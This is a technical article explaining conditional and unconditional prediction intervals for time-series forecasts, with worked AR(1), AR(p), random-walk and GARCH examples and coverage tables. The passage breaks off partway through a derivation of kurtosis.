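# Conditional and unconditional prediction intervals for time-series forecasts

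## What the two kinds of interval are

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value of a quantity with a stated probability, usually 95%. Forecasters calculate these intervals for time series, which are sequences of values recorded at successive dates, such as monthly inflation or the daily return on a portfolio. A *conditional interval* comes from the distribution of the future value given the series' recent values. An *unconditional interval* comes from the long-run distribution of the series and ignores those recent values. Both can contain the outcome 95% of the time, but they usually have different centres and widths, and they miss the outcome on different dates.

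Suppose a weather station records how far each day's temperature is above or below the seasonal average. Over many years, these departures follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5 degrees. Warm and cold spells fade gradually, so tomorrow's departure is on average 0.8 times today's, and it is normally distributed around that value with a standard deviation of 3 degrees. Today is 10 degrees warmer than average, and we want a 95% interval for tomorrow's departure.

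A normal distribution has 95% of its probability within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean. The long-run distribution therefore gives the same interval every day, from −9.8 to 9.8 degrees. The distribution given today's temperature is centred at 8 degrees and gives an interval from 2.1 to 13.9. Both are 95% intervals, but the percentage refers to different sets of dates. The unconditional interval contains the next day's value on 95% of all days. It does so on only 73% of days that follow a departure of 10 degrees, because its upper limit is then less than 2 degrees above the expected temperature.

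| Today's departure | Conditional interval for tomorrow | Coverage of the conditional interval | Coverage of the unconditional interval (−9.8 to 9.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.9 to 5.9 | 95% | 99.9% |
| 5 | −1.9 to 9.9 | 95% | 97% |
| 10 | 2.1 to 13.9 | 95% | 73% |
| 15 | 6.1 to 17.9 | 95% | 23% |
| Average over all days | varies | 95% | 95% |

On most days the unconditional interval is wider than it needs to be. Its coverage exceeds 95% whenever today's departure is less than about 6 degrees in either direction, which happens on roughly 78% of days. Coverage is below 95% on the other days, which brings the average back to 95%.

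### The distributions behind the intervals

An unconditional interval makes sense only if the series has a long-run distribution to take it from, as a stationary series does. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, a chapter of an online forecasting textbook, defines a stationary series as one whose statistical properties do not depend on when it is observed. This rules out series that have a trend or a seasonal pattern, or that wander without returning to any level. In the chapter's example, Google's share price over 2015 was not stationary but its daily changes were, so a forecaster could give an unconditional interval for the next change but not for the next price. TU Delft's *Time Series Stationarity* requires a constant mean and variance, and a covariance between two values that depends only on the time between them. For an interval to have exact 95% coverage, the whole shape of the distribution must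 also stay the same.

The *long-run distribution*, also called the marginal distribution, describes the value of the series on a date picked at random. The *conditional distribution* describes the future value given some information about the past. One can picture it as the collection of values that followed every history like the present one. This information is the *conditioning set*, which in the temperature example is a single number, today's departure. The forecast origin $T$ is the date on which the forecaster makes the forecast, and the horizon $h$ is the number of steps ahead, so the target is $Y_{T+h}$.

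Some authors call all these ranges confidence intervals, a usage that Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, advises against. A confidence interval estimates a fixed but unknown parameter, such as the long-run mean temperature, whereas a prediction interval is for a future value, which is still random at the time of the forecast. A century of data can shrink the confidence interval for the long-run mean almost to a point, but tomorrow's temperature will still scatter by 3 degrees around its expected value. The definitions and formulas in this section treat the parameters as known; estimating them adds a further source of error.

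### Two meanings of "unconditional"

Reference works do not agree on which probability the 95% is. MathWorld's *Prediction Interval* treats both the observed sample $X$ and the future value $Y$ as random, and requires

$$P_\theta[L(X)\le Y\le U(X)]\ge 1-\alpha$$

for every value of the parameter $\theta$, where $L$ and $U$ are the limits of the interval and $1-\alpha$ is the stated probability. This probability is an average over all the samples that might have arisen. The documentation of sktime, a Python library for time-series analysis, instead requires $P(a\le y'\le b\mid y)=c$, where $y$ is the series actually observed, $y'$ the future value and $c$ the stated probability. The temperature interval from −9.8 to 9.8 satisfies MathWorld's definition and fails sktime's.

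The word "unconditional" can therefore describe either how an interval is built or how it is evaluated. A forecaster builds an unconditional interval without the recent history. *Unconditional coverage* is the probability that an interval contains the outcome, averaged over all histories, and *conditional coverage* is the same probability given the conditioning set. A conditional interval also has unconditional coverage, which is 95% in the temperature example.

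Simple averaging shows why. Suppose the history can be in any of several states $s$, that state $s$ occurs with probability $p(s)$, and that the interval contains the outcome with probability $C(s)$ when the history is in that state. Then

$$\text{unconditional coverage}=\sum_s p(s)\,C(s).$$

If $C(s)=0.95$ in every state, the sum is 0.95 because the state probabilities add to 1. (With a continuous state, such as a temperature, an integral replaces the sum.) But the sum can also be 0.95 when $C(s)$ is not 0.95 in any state. For example, if a calm state occurs on 80% of dates and has 99% coverage, and a disturbed state occurs on the other 20% and has 79% coverage, the average is $0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.79=0.95$, although coverage is not 95% on any date.

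Allen, Burnello and Ziegel (2025), in *Assessing the conditional calibration of interval forecasts*, prove a version of this result in which the conditioning set is the interval itself. They call an interval forecast auto-calibrated if, whenever the forecaster issues a particular pair of limits, the outcome falls below the lower limit and above the upper limit with the right probabilities. Auto-calibration implies correct coverage on average, but the converse is not true in general. The two requirements are equivalent for a continuous outcome if the interval never changes. The range from −9.8 to 9.8 is the same every day, so it gives no information about any particular day. It is therefore auto-calibrated, and fails only when the conditioning set includes today's temperature. A claim of conditional coverage is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the conditioning information.

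Using the history is not enough to give an interval conditional coverage. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) showed this in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* with a simulation of 10,000 forecasts. For each forecast, they drew a number $m$ from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 to represent everything a forecaster could know at the time. They then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with mean $m$ and variance 1. Their "ideal" forecaster issues exactly that distribution. Their "climatological" forecaster always issues the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and variance 2, which corresponds to the unconditional interval. A third forecaster, based on an example by the meteorologist Hamill, sees $m$ but misuses it every time. Its forecast is equally likely to be centred half a unit too high, to be centred half a unit too low, or to have the right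 centre but a variance of 1.69 instead of 1.

Gneiting and colleagues then applied a common check, a histogram of where the outcomes fell within the forecast distributions. It should be flat for a good forecaster, and it was essentially flat for all of these because their errors offset one another. For example, 95% intervals from Hamill's forecaster contain the outcome 92% of the time when the centre is off and 99% when the variance is too large, which averages to about 94.4%. Someone who only counted hits would need a long record to notice anything wrong, so tests for failures in particular states have to do more than count hits.

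### Two models of how the past matters

What belongs in the conditioning set depends on how the series carries its past forward. The simplest useful model is the first-order autoregression, or AR(1):

$$Y_t=\mu+\phi\,(Y_{t-1}-\mu)+\varepsilon_t .$$

Here $\mu$ is the long-run mean, and $\phi$ is the fraction of the last departure from the mean that carries over, on average, to the next date. When $\phi$ is near 1, departures fade slowly. When it is 0, past values don't affect the next one. When it is negative, the series tends to jump from one side of its mean to the other. The term $\varepsilon_t$ is the *innovation*, the part of the new value that cannot be predicted from the past. The innovations are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The temperature series is an AR(1) with $\mu=0$, $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma=3$. Stationarity requires $-1<\phi<1$. At $\phi=1$ the series is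 a random walk, which has no long-run distribution and therefore no unconditional interval.

In an AR(1) with known parameters, a forecaster needs only the last value of the observed series. In an AR(p), each value is a weighted sum of the previous $p$ values plus a constant and an innovation, so the future depends on the observed series only through its last $p$ values. *Prediction intervals for quantile autoregression* (Novoa and Sánchez-Sellero, 2025) uses this fact to simulate future observations.

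The history moves the centre of an AR(1) forecast and leaves its spread alone. Engle (1982), in *Autoregressive Conditional Heteroscedasticity with Estimates of the Variance of United Kingdom Inflation*, thought this too restrictive for real series, in which large errors tend to follow large errors, and proposed models whose variance also depends on the past. Bollerslev, Engle and Nelson, surveying the models that followed, describe the key insight as the same distinction between conditional and unconditional that had already made linear time-series models successful, now applied to variances. The most widely used member of the family is GARCH(1,1), short for generalised autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity:

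$$Y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t,\qquad \varepsilon_t=\sigma_t z_t,\qquad \sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2 .$$

The $z_t$ are independent draws with mean 0 and variance 1, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the innovation at date $t$ given the past. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how strongly the last squared innovation affects the next variance, and $\beta$ sets how much of the last variance persists. The constant $\omega$ keeps the variance above zero and helps to set its long-run level, $\omega/(1-\alpha-\beta)$, which exists when $\omega$ is positive, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are not negative, and $\alpha+\beta$ is below 1.

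Engle (2001), in *GARCH 101*, reads the equation for the next variance as a weighted average of the long-run variance, with weight $1-\alpha-\beta$, the previous variance forecast, with weight $\beta$, and the latest squared surprise, with weight $\alpha$. If a share index has a long-run daily standard deviation of 1%, the forecast for today was 2%, and today's unexpected return was 3%, then weights of 0.02, 0.90 and 0.08, which Engle gives as typical of daily data, produce a new variance of $0.02\times1+0.90\times4+0.08\times9=4.34$. The new standard deviation is 2.08%, a little above the previous forecast and far above the long-run level.

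The last value is not enough for a GARCH forecast, because $\sigma_{t-1}^2$ itself depends on earlier surprises. Beutner, Heinemann and Smeekes (2019), in *A Justification of Conditional Confidence Intervals*, make this explicit by substituting the variance equation into itself again and again, which gives

$$\sigma_{T+1}^2=\alpha\left(\varepsilon_T^2+\beta\,\varepsilon_{T-1}^2+\beta^2\,\varepsilon_{T-2}^2+\cdots\right)+\frac{\omega}{1-\beta} .$$

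The conditioning set is the whole past, and the weight on each squared surprise is multiplied by $\beta$ for each step back in time.

### How the two variances are related

The long-run variance and the conditional variance are tied together by an identity, the law of total variance. Write $H_T$ for the history up to the forecast origin. For any stationary series with a finite variance,

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_{T+1})=E\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y_{T+1}\mid H_T)\big]+\operatorname{Var}\big(E[Y_{T+1}\mid H_T]\big).$$

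The long-run variance equals the average conditional variance plus the variance of the conditional mean. If $m$ is the conditional mean, the next value's departure from the long-run mean $\mu$ is the sum of $Y_{T+1}-m$ and $m-\mu$. The long-run variance is the square of this sum, averaged over all histories. The squared terms average to these two variances, and the cross-product averages to zero because $Y_{T+1}-m$ has mean zero given any history.

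In the temperature series, the long-run variance of 25 is the sum of the conditional variance, which is 9 on every date, and the variance of the conditional mean. The conditional mean is 0.8 times today's departure, so its variance is $0.64\times25=16$. For an AR(1) in general, the long-run variance is $\sigma^2/(1-\phi^2)$, so a more persistent series has a larger gap between the long-run and conditional variances. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the long-run variance is 2, with the conditional variance and the variance of the conditional mean each equal to 1.

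The average conditional variance can never exceed the long-run variance, because the variance of the conditional mean cannot be negative. This bound applies only to the average, so the conditional variance on a particular date may exceed the long-run variance. That cannot happen in an AR(1), where the conditional variance is the same on every date. In a GARCH(1,1) with a constant mean, the variance of the conditional mean is zero, so the average conditional variance equals the long-run variance. Unless the conditional variance is constant, it must therefore be above the long-run variance on some dates and below it on others.

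Engle's 2001 article gives an example of a date when forecast volatility was well above its ten-year level. For a portfolio of shares and bonds, the GARCH forecast made on 23 March 2000 put the next day's standard deviation at 1.46%, compared with 0.83% over the preceding ten years. The forecast variance was about three times the ten-year variance.

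## Working out both intervals for an autoregressive series

For an AR(1) with normal innovations, a forecaster can calculate both intervals from three numbers: the autoregressive coefficient $\phi$, the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the innovations, and the last observed value $y_T$. Suppose the series has mean zero. (For any other mean, subtract it from the last value before starting and add it back to the limits at the end.) The 95% intervals for the value $h$ steps ahead are

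$$\text{unconditional:}\quad 0\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\phi^2}}$$

$$\text{conditional:}\quad \phi^h y_T\;\pm\;1.96\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-\phi^2}}\,\sqrt{1-\phi^{2h}}$$

The unconditional interval depends on neither $y_T$ nor $h$, so it is the same on every date and at every horizon. The centre of the conditional interval depends on both, and its width depends only on $h$.

### Where the formulas come from

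In the model $Y_t=\phi Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, the innovation is independent of the previous value, so the variance of $Y_t$ is $\phi^2$ times the variance of $Y_{t-1}$, plus $\sigma^2$. A stationary series has the same variance on both dates. Calling it $\gamma_0$, we get

$$\gamma_0=\phi^2\gamma_0+\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \gamma_0=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}.$$

The series is a weighted sum of past normal innovations, so its long-run distribution is normal with mean 0 and variance $\gamma_0$. This distribution gives the unconditional interval.

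For the conditional interval, the University of Western Ontario's *Forecasting the AR(1) Time Series Model* substitutes the model equation into itself until only the last observed value and later innovations remain:

$$Y_{T+h}=\phi^hY_T+\left(\varepsilon_{T+h}+\phi\,\varepsilon_{T+h-1}+\cdots+\phi^{h-1}\varepsilon_{T+1}\right).$$

At the forecast origin the forecaster knows the first term. Everything in the bracket lies in the future and has mean zero, so the conditional mean is $\phi^hy_T$. The innovations are independent, so their variances add up to a geometric series:

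$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_{T+h}\mid Y_T)=\sigma^2\left(1+\phi^2+\cdots+\phi^{2(h-1)}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{1-\phi^{2h}}{1-\phi^2}=\gamma_0\left(1-\phi^{2h}\right).$$

The conditional variance at horizon $h$, written $v_h$, can also be computed step by step from $v_h=\phi^2v_{h-1}+\sigma^2$, starting at $v_0=0$ because the last value is known. Kopeć, Przybyłowicz and Wiącek (2026), in *Neural Network-Based Estimation of Time-Dependent Parameters in AR(p) Processes*, use the same recursion for series whose coefficients change over time, with the current values of $\phi$ and $\sigma$ at each step. When the coefficients are constant, the long-run variance $\gamma_0$ is the only value the recursion leaves unchanged. The conditional variance rises towards it from zero, and the remaining gap, $\phi^{2h}\gamma_0$, is multiplied by $\phi^2$ at each step. By the law of total variance, this gap equals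 the variance of the conditional mean.

The means and variances above don't depend on the innovations being normal, but the multiplier 1.96 does. Kopeć and colleagues also work out the case of Laplace innovations, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. If the innovations have a standard deviation of 1, the one-step 95% interval extends 2.12 on either side of its centre instead of 1.96. Two steps ahead, the forecast error is a sum of two Laplace variables and no longer has a Laplace distribution, so the multiplier changes with the horizon. With normal innovations, the multiplier stays at 1.96 because a sum of independent normal variables is normal.

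### A worked example

The temperature series, measured in units of 3 degrees, has $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$. Its long-run variance is $1/0.36=2.78$ and its long-run standard deviation is 1.67, so the unconditional interval is $0\pm3.27$. The one-step conditional interval is $0.8\,y_T\pm1.96$, which is 0.6 times as wide.

The table shows the conditional intervals after a last value of 4, which is 2.4 long-run standard deviations above the mean.

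| Horizon | Centre | Conditional interval | Width relative to the unconditional interval (−3.27 to 3.27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.20 | 1.24 to 5.16 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.05 to 5.07 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 1.31 | −1.78 to 4.40 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.43 | −2.82 to 3.68 | 0.99 |

As the horizon grows, the conditional interval's width approaches its unconditional value faster than its centre does, because the width depends on $\phi^{2h}$ and the centre on $\phi^h$. Five steps ahead, the conditional interval is only 6% narrower than the unconditional one, but its centre is still a third of the way from the mean to the last value. By ten steps, a forecaster loses little by using the unconditional interval.

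If the last value were 0, the one-step interval would be −1.96 to 1.96. Its width would still be 3.92, compared with 6.53 for the unconditional interval. In this model, conditioning moves the interval's centre by an amount that depends on the last value, but it narrows the interval by the same amount at every date.

The advantage in width depends heavily on persistence. At one step the ratio of the widths is $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$:

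| $\phi$ | Unconditional interval, with $\sigma=1$ | One-step width ratio | Steps ahead at which the ratio first reaches 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1.96 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 0.5 | ±2.26 | 0.87 | 2 |
| 0.8 | ±3.27 | 0.60 | 6 |
| 0.95 | ±6.28 | 0.31 | 23 |
| 0.99 | ±13.89 | 0.14 | 116 |

The one-step conditional interval extends 1.96 on either side of its centre in every row. The ratio falls as $\phi$ grows because innovations fade more slowly and add more to the long-run spread. Knowing the last value shortens the interval by only 13% at $\phi=0.5$, which many people would call a substantial correlation between neighbouring values. Negative coefficients give the same ratios, since the width depends on $\phi$ only through $\phi^2$, but the centre alternates between the two sides of the mean. With $\phi=-0.8$ and a last value of 4, the centre is −3.20 at one step and 2.56 at two.

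The University of Western Ontario notes fit an AR(1) to a series of inflation-bond yields, with an estimated mean of 2.29, a coefficient of 0.854 and an innovation variance of 0.019. If we treat these estimates as exact (which understates the uncertainty), the long-run standard deviation is 0.265 and the unconditional interval runs from 1.77 to 2.81. If the latest yield were 2.60, the conditional interval for the next one would run from 2.28 to 2.82. The upper limits are almost the same, so conditioning narrows the interval almost entirely by raising the lower limit, which excludes a fall of half a point or more.

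Conditioning on the observed data also improves point forecasts. Pollock, in *Forecasting with ARMA Models*, proves that no function of the observed data has a smaller mean squared error than the conditional mean. A forecaster who knows only the long-run distribution can do no better than to forecast its mean. When $\phi=0.8$ and $\sigma=1$, always forecasting the long-run mean of zero gives a mean squared error of 2.78, while forecasting $0.8\,y_T$ gives 1.

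### How often the unconditional interval is right after a given last value

The conditional interval has 95% coverage after every last value, by construction. For the unconditional interval, write $U=1.96\sqrt{\gamma_0}$ for its upper limit and $\omega_h=\sqrt{\gamma_0(1-\phi^{2h})}$ for the conditional standard deviation. After a last value of $y$, the outcome is normal with mean $\phi^hy$ and standard deviation $\omega_h$, so the probability that it lies between $-U$ and $U$ is

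$$C_h(y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{U-\phi^hy}{\omega_h}\right)-\Phi\!\left(\frac{-U-\phi^hy}{\omega_h}\right),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. Gonçalves and Ng (2024), in *Imputation of Counterfactual Outcomes when the Errors are Predictable*, derive this formula for the errors of an economic model.

With $\phi=0.8$, $\sigma=1$ and a last value of 4, the expected next value is 3.2, just below the unconditional interval's upper limit of 3.27. The next value is therefore almost as likely to be above the limit as below it, and coverage is 52.7%. After a last value of 0, both limits are more than three conditional standard deviations from the expected next value, so the interval almost always contains the outcome.

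| Horizon | Coverage after a last value of 0 | After 2 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 95.2% | 52.7% |
| 2 | 98.9% | 93.9% | 70.9% |
| 5 | 96.2% | 94.5% | 89.1% |
| 10 | 95.1% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

Coverage approaches 95% in every column as the horizon grows, but not always steadily. When the last value is 2, coverage dips at two steps because the spread of outcomes grows by 28% between one and two steps ahead, while their centre moves only from 1.6 to 1.28.

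Gonçalves and Ng study estimates of what would have happened without a policy or event, such as the path of German GDP without reunification in 1990. The errors of the models that supply these estimates are often autocorrelated, so the last error before the event helps to predict the next one. They simulated series of 200 observations with errors that followed an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.8, and fixed the last error at about 2.7 long-run standard deviations above its mean. Standard intervals, which ignored that error, contained the next value 40% of the time, compared with 95% for intervals that used it. The formula gives 38% for the standard intervals when the parameters are known, so estimating the model made little difference. Averaged over all possible last errors, both kinds of interval had about the right coverage.

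In the example with $\phi=0.8$, the last value is 4 or more away from zero on only 1.6% of dates. The average coverage is still exactly 95%. If the last value $Y_T$ is drawn from the long-run distribution, it is normal with variance $\gamma_0$. Then $\phi Y_T+\varepsilon_{T+1}$ is also normal, with variance $\phi^2\gamma_0+\sigma^2=\gamma_0$, so it lies within 1.96 long-run standard deviations of zero with probability 0.95. The same argument works at any horizon.

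The unconditional interval's misses also come in runs. If today's value is outside the interval, tomorrow's has about a 44% chance of being outside it too. The one-step conditional interval misses only when the innovation exceeds 1.96 in absolute value. Because the innovations are independent, the chance of a miss is 5% whatever happened the day before.

Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026), in *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, find a similar pattern when the forecaster takes a limit from past data instead of a known distribution. They simulated an AR(1) and used 50 observations to set an upper limit meant to have 90% coverage. As they raised the coefficient, the limit's coverage of the next value, given those observations, was more often close to 100% and also more often below 85%. The effect weakened as they moved the target further ahead. They show that the part of the effect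 due to dependence between the target and the earlier data is at most of order $|\phi|^h$.

### Series with more than one lag

A mean-zero AR(p) series follows $Y_t=\phi_1Y_{t-1}+\cdots+\phi_pY_{t-p}+\varepsilon_t$. The conditioning set is now the last $p$ values. *Processus aléatoires et applications* (2024) points out that blocks of $p$ successive values form a Markov chain (a process whose future depends on its past only through its present state), although the individual values do not when $p$ is 2 or more. *The adjustment of prediction intervals to account for errors in parameter estimation* (Kabaila and He, 2004) mentions the same $p$ values as a proposed conditioning set when the coefficients are estimated.

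The centre of the conditional interval comes from running the model forward with every future innovation set to zero:

$$\hat Y_{T+h}=\phi_1\hat Y_{T+h-1}+\cdots+\phi_p\hat Y_{T+h-p},$$

where the observed values take the place of forecasts for dates up to $T$. For the width, Kushnarev (2025), in *25 Spring 439/639 TSA*, a set of lecture notes, writes the series as a weighted sum of its innovations. The weight $\psi_j$ is the effect that an innovation still has $j$ steps later. In an AR(p), the weights start from $\psi_0=1$ and follow the same recursion, $\psi_j=\phi_1\psi_{j-1}+\cdots+\phi_p\psi_{j-p}$, with zero for any weight before $\psi_0$. Then

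$$\operatorname{Var}(Y_{T+h}\mid\text{last }p\text{ values})=\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}\psi_j^2,\qquad \gamma_0=\sigma^2\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\psi_j^2 .$$

In an AR(1), $\psi_j=\phi^j$, and the two variances are the geometric series from before. The conditional variance is a partial sum of the series for the long-run variance, so it can never exceed the long-run variance, and it doesn't depend on the observed values. The formula for the coverage of the unconditional interval still holds, with $\hat Y_{T+h}$ in place of $\phi^hy$ and the new conditional standard deviation in place of $\omega_h$.

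For example, an AR(2) with $\phi_1=1.3$, $\phi_2=-0.4$ and $\sigma=1$ has weights that begin 1, 1.3, 1.29, 1.157, so the conditional variance is 1 at one step and $1+1.3^2=2.69$ at two. The long-run variance is 8.64, which makes the unconditional interval $0\pm5.76$. The ratio of conditional to unconditional width is 0.34 at one step, 0.56 at two, 0.88 at five and 0.99 at ten.

Suppose the last value of this series is 4. If the value before it was 2, the series has been rising, the centre for the next value is $1.3\times4-0.4\times2=4.4$, and the one-step interval is 2.44 to 6.36. If the value before it was 6, the series has been falling, the centre is 2.8, and the interval is 0.84 to 4.76. A forecaster who used only the last value would give the same interval in both cases.

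Extra lags can greatly slow the approach to the long-run distribution. In a MathWorks example, each value depends on the values 1 and 12 steps earlier, with coefficients of 0.7 and 0.25 and an innovation variance of 2. The forecast variance is 7.90 after 150 steps, against a long-run variance of 7.99. The conditional interval is then 0.994 times as wide as the unconditional one, a ratio that the AR(1) with $\phi=0.8$ reaches in ten steps. The centre of the interval also need not return steadily to the long-run mean. In *STAT 520*, Hitchcock fits an AR(3) to the square roots of a series of hare numbers, and the forecasts are still cycling 25 years ahead.

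### The random walk

At $\phi=1$ the AR(1) becomes a random walk, $Y_t=Y_{t-1}+\varepsilon_t$, and every innovation stays in the series permanently. The lecture notes *Nonstationary Time Series Models* show that the variance $t$ steps after a starting value $Y_0$ is $\operatorname{Var}(Y_0)+t\sigma^2$, which grows without limit. The equation for the long-run variance becomes $\gamma_0=\gamma_0+\sigma^2$, which has no finite solution unless $\sigma$ is zero. A random walk therefore has no unconditional interval.

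The standard deviation of a random walk sample tends to keep growing as the sample gets longer, so even in a long sample it does not estimate a fixed quantity and cannot substitute for an unconditional standard deviation. A range based on it would describe only the values the series happened to take during the sample period.

The conditional interval causes no difficulty. The sum $1+\phi^2+\cdots+\phi^{2(h-1)}$ has $h$ terms, each equal to 1 when $\phi=1$, so the conditional variance is $h\sigma^2$ and the interval is

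$$y_T\pm1.96\,\sigma\sqrt h .$$

The conditional interval for a random walk is centred on the last value at every horizon. If the series drifts by a constant amount $\delta$ per step, the centre becomes $y_T+h\delta$ and the width is the same as without drift. The changes in a random walk are independent draws from one distribution, so they do have an unconditional interval, $\delta\pm1.96\,\sigma$. Adding it to the last value gives the one-step conditional interval for the level.

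Over short horizons, a random walk and a very persistent stationary series have similar conditional intervals. With $\sigma=1$, the ten-step interval has a half-width of 6.20 for the random walk and 5.93 for an AR(1) with $\phi=0.99$. At 100 steps, the half-widths are 19.60 and 12.93. Beyond that, the AR(1) half-width levels off at 13.89, the half-width of its unconditional interval, while the random-walk interval keeps widening.

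## Working out both intervals when volatility changes over time

In an autoregression, the conditional interval has the same width on every date. That constant width does not suit returns on shares and currencies, because large daily moves, up or down, tend to come close together, and quiet days tend to follow quiet days. Economists call this pattern volatility clustering, where volatility means the standard deviation of the next value given the past. After a turbulent week, a forecaster may have no idea whether tomorrow's return will be positive or negative, but has good reason to give a wider interval than after a quiet month.

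In the simplest model in Engle's 1982 paper, the variance of the next innovation is a constant plus a multiple of the last squared innovation. A large innovation then raises the variance for only one period, and making the effect last longer requires more lags. For quarterly inflation, Engle used four lags with weights fixed in advance at 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Bollerslev (1986), in *Generalized autoregressive conditional heteroskedasticity*, added past variances to the equation, so that one extra parameter can replace many lags.

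### The long-run variance and the next-step variance

Take a GARCH(1,1) series with mean zero and normal $z_t$. Each value is $\varepsilon_t=\sigma_tz_t$, and the variance equation is $\sigma_t^2=\omega+\alpha\,\varepsilon_{t-1}^2+\beta\,\sigma_{t-1}^2$. Because $z_t$ has variance 1 and is independent of $\sigma_t$, the long-run average of $\varepsilon_t^2$ equals that of $\sigma_t^2$. Call this average $\bar\sigma^2$. Averaging both sides of the equation gives

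$$\bar\sigma^2=\omega+\alpha\bar\sigma^2+\beta\bar\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \bar\sigma^2=\frac{\omega}{1-\alpha-\beta}.$$

With $\omega=0.05$, $\alpha=0.10$ and $\beta=0.85$, the long-run variance is $0.05/0.05=1$.

To find the next-step variance $\sigma_{T+1}^2$, the forecaster runs the equation through the observed data from the first date to the last. The recursion needs a starting value, and *Forecasting returns and volatilities in GARCH processes using the bootstrap* (Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, 2000) uses the estimated long-run variance. The effect of this choice fades quickly. When $\beta=0.85$, the starting value has a weight of only 0.0003 after 50 observations.

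With these parameters, a return of 3 on a day when the variance was 1 raises the next day's variance to 1.80. A long run of returns near zero would bring the variance down towards its lower limit of $0.05/0.15=0.33$. The variance has no upper limit, but going from 1 to 3 in a single day would take a return of 4.6 standard deviations, so a variance of 3 usually results from several large returns close together.

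### A calm date and a turbulent date

The one-step conditional interval is $0\pm1.96\,\sigma_{T+1}$. The unconditional interval is approximately $0\pm1.96$, because the long-run variance is 1. (It is only approximate because the long-run distribution is not normal, even though each $z_t$ is.)

| Next-step variance | Conditional interval | Coverage of the fixed band ±1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | ±1.39 | 99.4% |
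| 1 | ±1.96 | 95.0% |
| 2 | ±2.77 | 83.4% |
| 3 | ±3.39 | 74.2% |

In this model, conditioning leaves the centre of the interval at zero and changes its width, whereas in the AR(1) it moved the centre and shortened the interval by the same amount on every date. When the next-step variance is 0.5, the conditional interval is 29% shorter than the fixed band. When the variance is 3, the conditional interval is 73% longer, and it needs the extra length because the fixed band would miss about one outcome in four. With these parameters, the variance is above its long-run level on a little over a third of dates, and on those dates the conditional interval is longer than the fixed band.

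The same pattern appeared in Engle's data on British inflation from 1958 to 1977. Engle fitted one model with a constant variance and another with a changing variance, then counted the quarters in which each model's error exceeded two standard deviations. A correct model should have produced about 3.5 such quarters. The constant-variance model produced 5, only slightly more, but all of them fell between early 1974 and mid-1976. The changing-variance model produced 3, and they were more spread out. Its forecast standard deviation ranged from 0.5% to 2.2%, so its widest interval was more than four times as wide as its narrowest. These counts are small and come from the same data used to fit the models, so they illustrate the pattern but don't prove it.

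### Variance forecasts several steps ahead

At the forecast origin, the forecaster knows $\sigma_{T+1}^2$ exactly (if the parameters are known), but $\sigma_{T+2}^2$ depends on the innovation at $T+1$, which has not happened yet. The expected square of that innovation is $\sigma_{T+1}^2$, so

$$E[\sigma_{T+2}^2\mid H_T]=\omega+(\alpha+\beta)\,\sigma_{T+1}^2 .$$

Since $\omega=(1-\alpha-\beta)\bar\sigma^2$, the expected gap from the long-run variance at $T+2$ is $\alpha+\beta$ times the gap at $T+1$. Repeating the step gives the forecast for any horizon:

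$$E[\sigma_{T+h}^2\mid H_T]=\bar\sigma^2+(\alpha+\beta)^{h-1}\left(\sigma_{T+1}^2-\bar\sigma^2\right).$$

The sum $\alpha+\beta$ therefore determines how quickly the forecast variance approaches its long-run value, just as $\phi$ determines how quickly the forecast level of an AR(1) approaches its mean. In the example the sum is 0.95, so 5% of the remaining gap closes at each step. The gap halves in $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.95=13.5$ steps, which is the half-life of a volatility shock.

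| Horizon | Variance forecast and half-width, calm start | Variance forecast and half-width, turbulent start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50, ±1.39 | 3.00, ±3.39 |
| 5 | 0.59, ±1.51 | 2.63, ±3.18 |
| 10 | 0.68, ±1.62 | 2.26, ±2.95 |
| 20 | 0.81, ±1.77 | 1.75, ±2.60 |
| 60 | 0.98, ±1.94 | 1.10, ±2.05 |

As the forecast horizon grows, the conditional interval widens toward the unconditional one if the forecast starts in a calm period and narrows toward it if the forecast starts in a turbulent one. This narrowing never happens in an autoregression with constant variance.

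Real series can be more persistent than this example. Pascual and colleagues fitted a GARCH(1,1) to daily returns on the IBEX-35, the main index of the Madrid stock market, from January 1996 to March 2000. Their estimates were $\alpha=0.106$ and $\beta=0.887$, which imply a half-life of about 93 trading days. Small errors in the estimates can change the half-life a lot. If $\alpha+\beta$ were 0.985 instead of 0.993, it would be 46 days. Finding out how far ahead volatility forecasts are useful in practice therefore depends partly on testing.

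### Why the long-run distribution has fat tails

In this model, the next value is normally distributed given the past, but a value from a randomly chosen date is not, because the variance changes from date to date. If the variance were 0.5 on 80% of dates and 3 on the other 20%, the average variance would still be 1. The band ±1.96 would contain 94.4% of values, close to the 95% for a normal distribution with the same variance. But 1.7% of values would be more than 3 away from zero, compared with 0.27% for that normal distribution, and almost all of them would come from the turbulent dates. The calm dates would also produce more values very close to zero.

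*Kurtosis* measures this effect. It is the average fourth power of the departure from the mean, divided by the square of the variance, and it equals 3 for any normal distribution. The average of $z_t^4$ is 3, so in a GARCH model with normal $z_t$

$$\text{kurtosis}=3\,\frac{E[\sigma_t^4]}{\left(E[\sigma_t^2]\right)^2}.$$

The average of a squared quantity is at least as large as the square of its average, so the kurtosis is above 3 whenever the variance changes. To find its value, square the variance equation and average both sides. The result is

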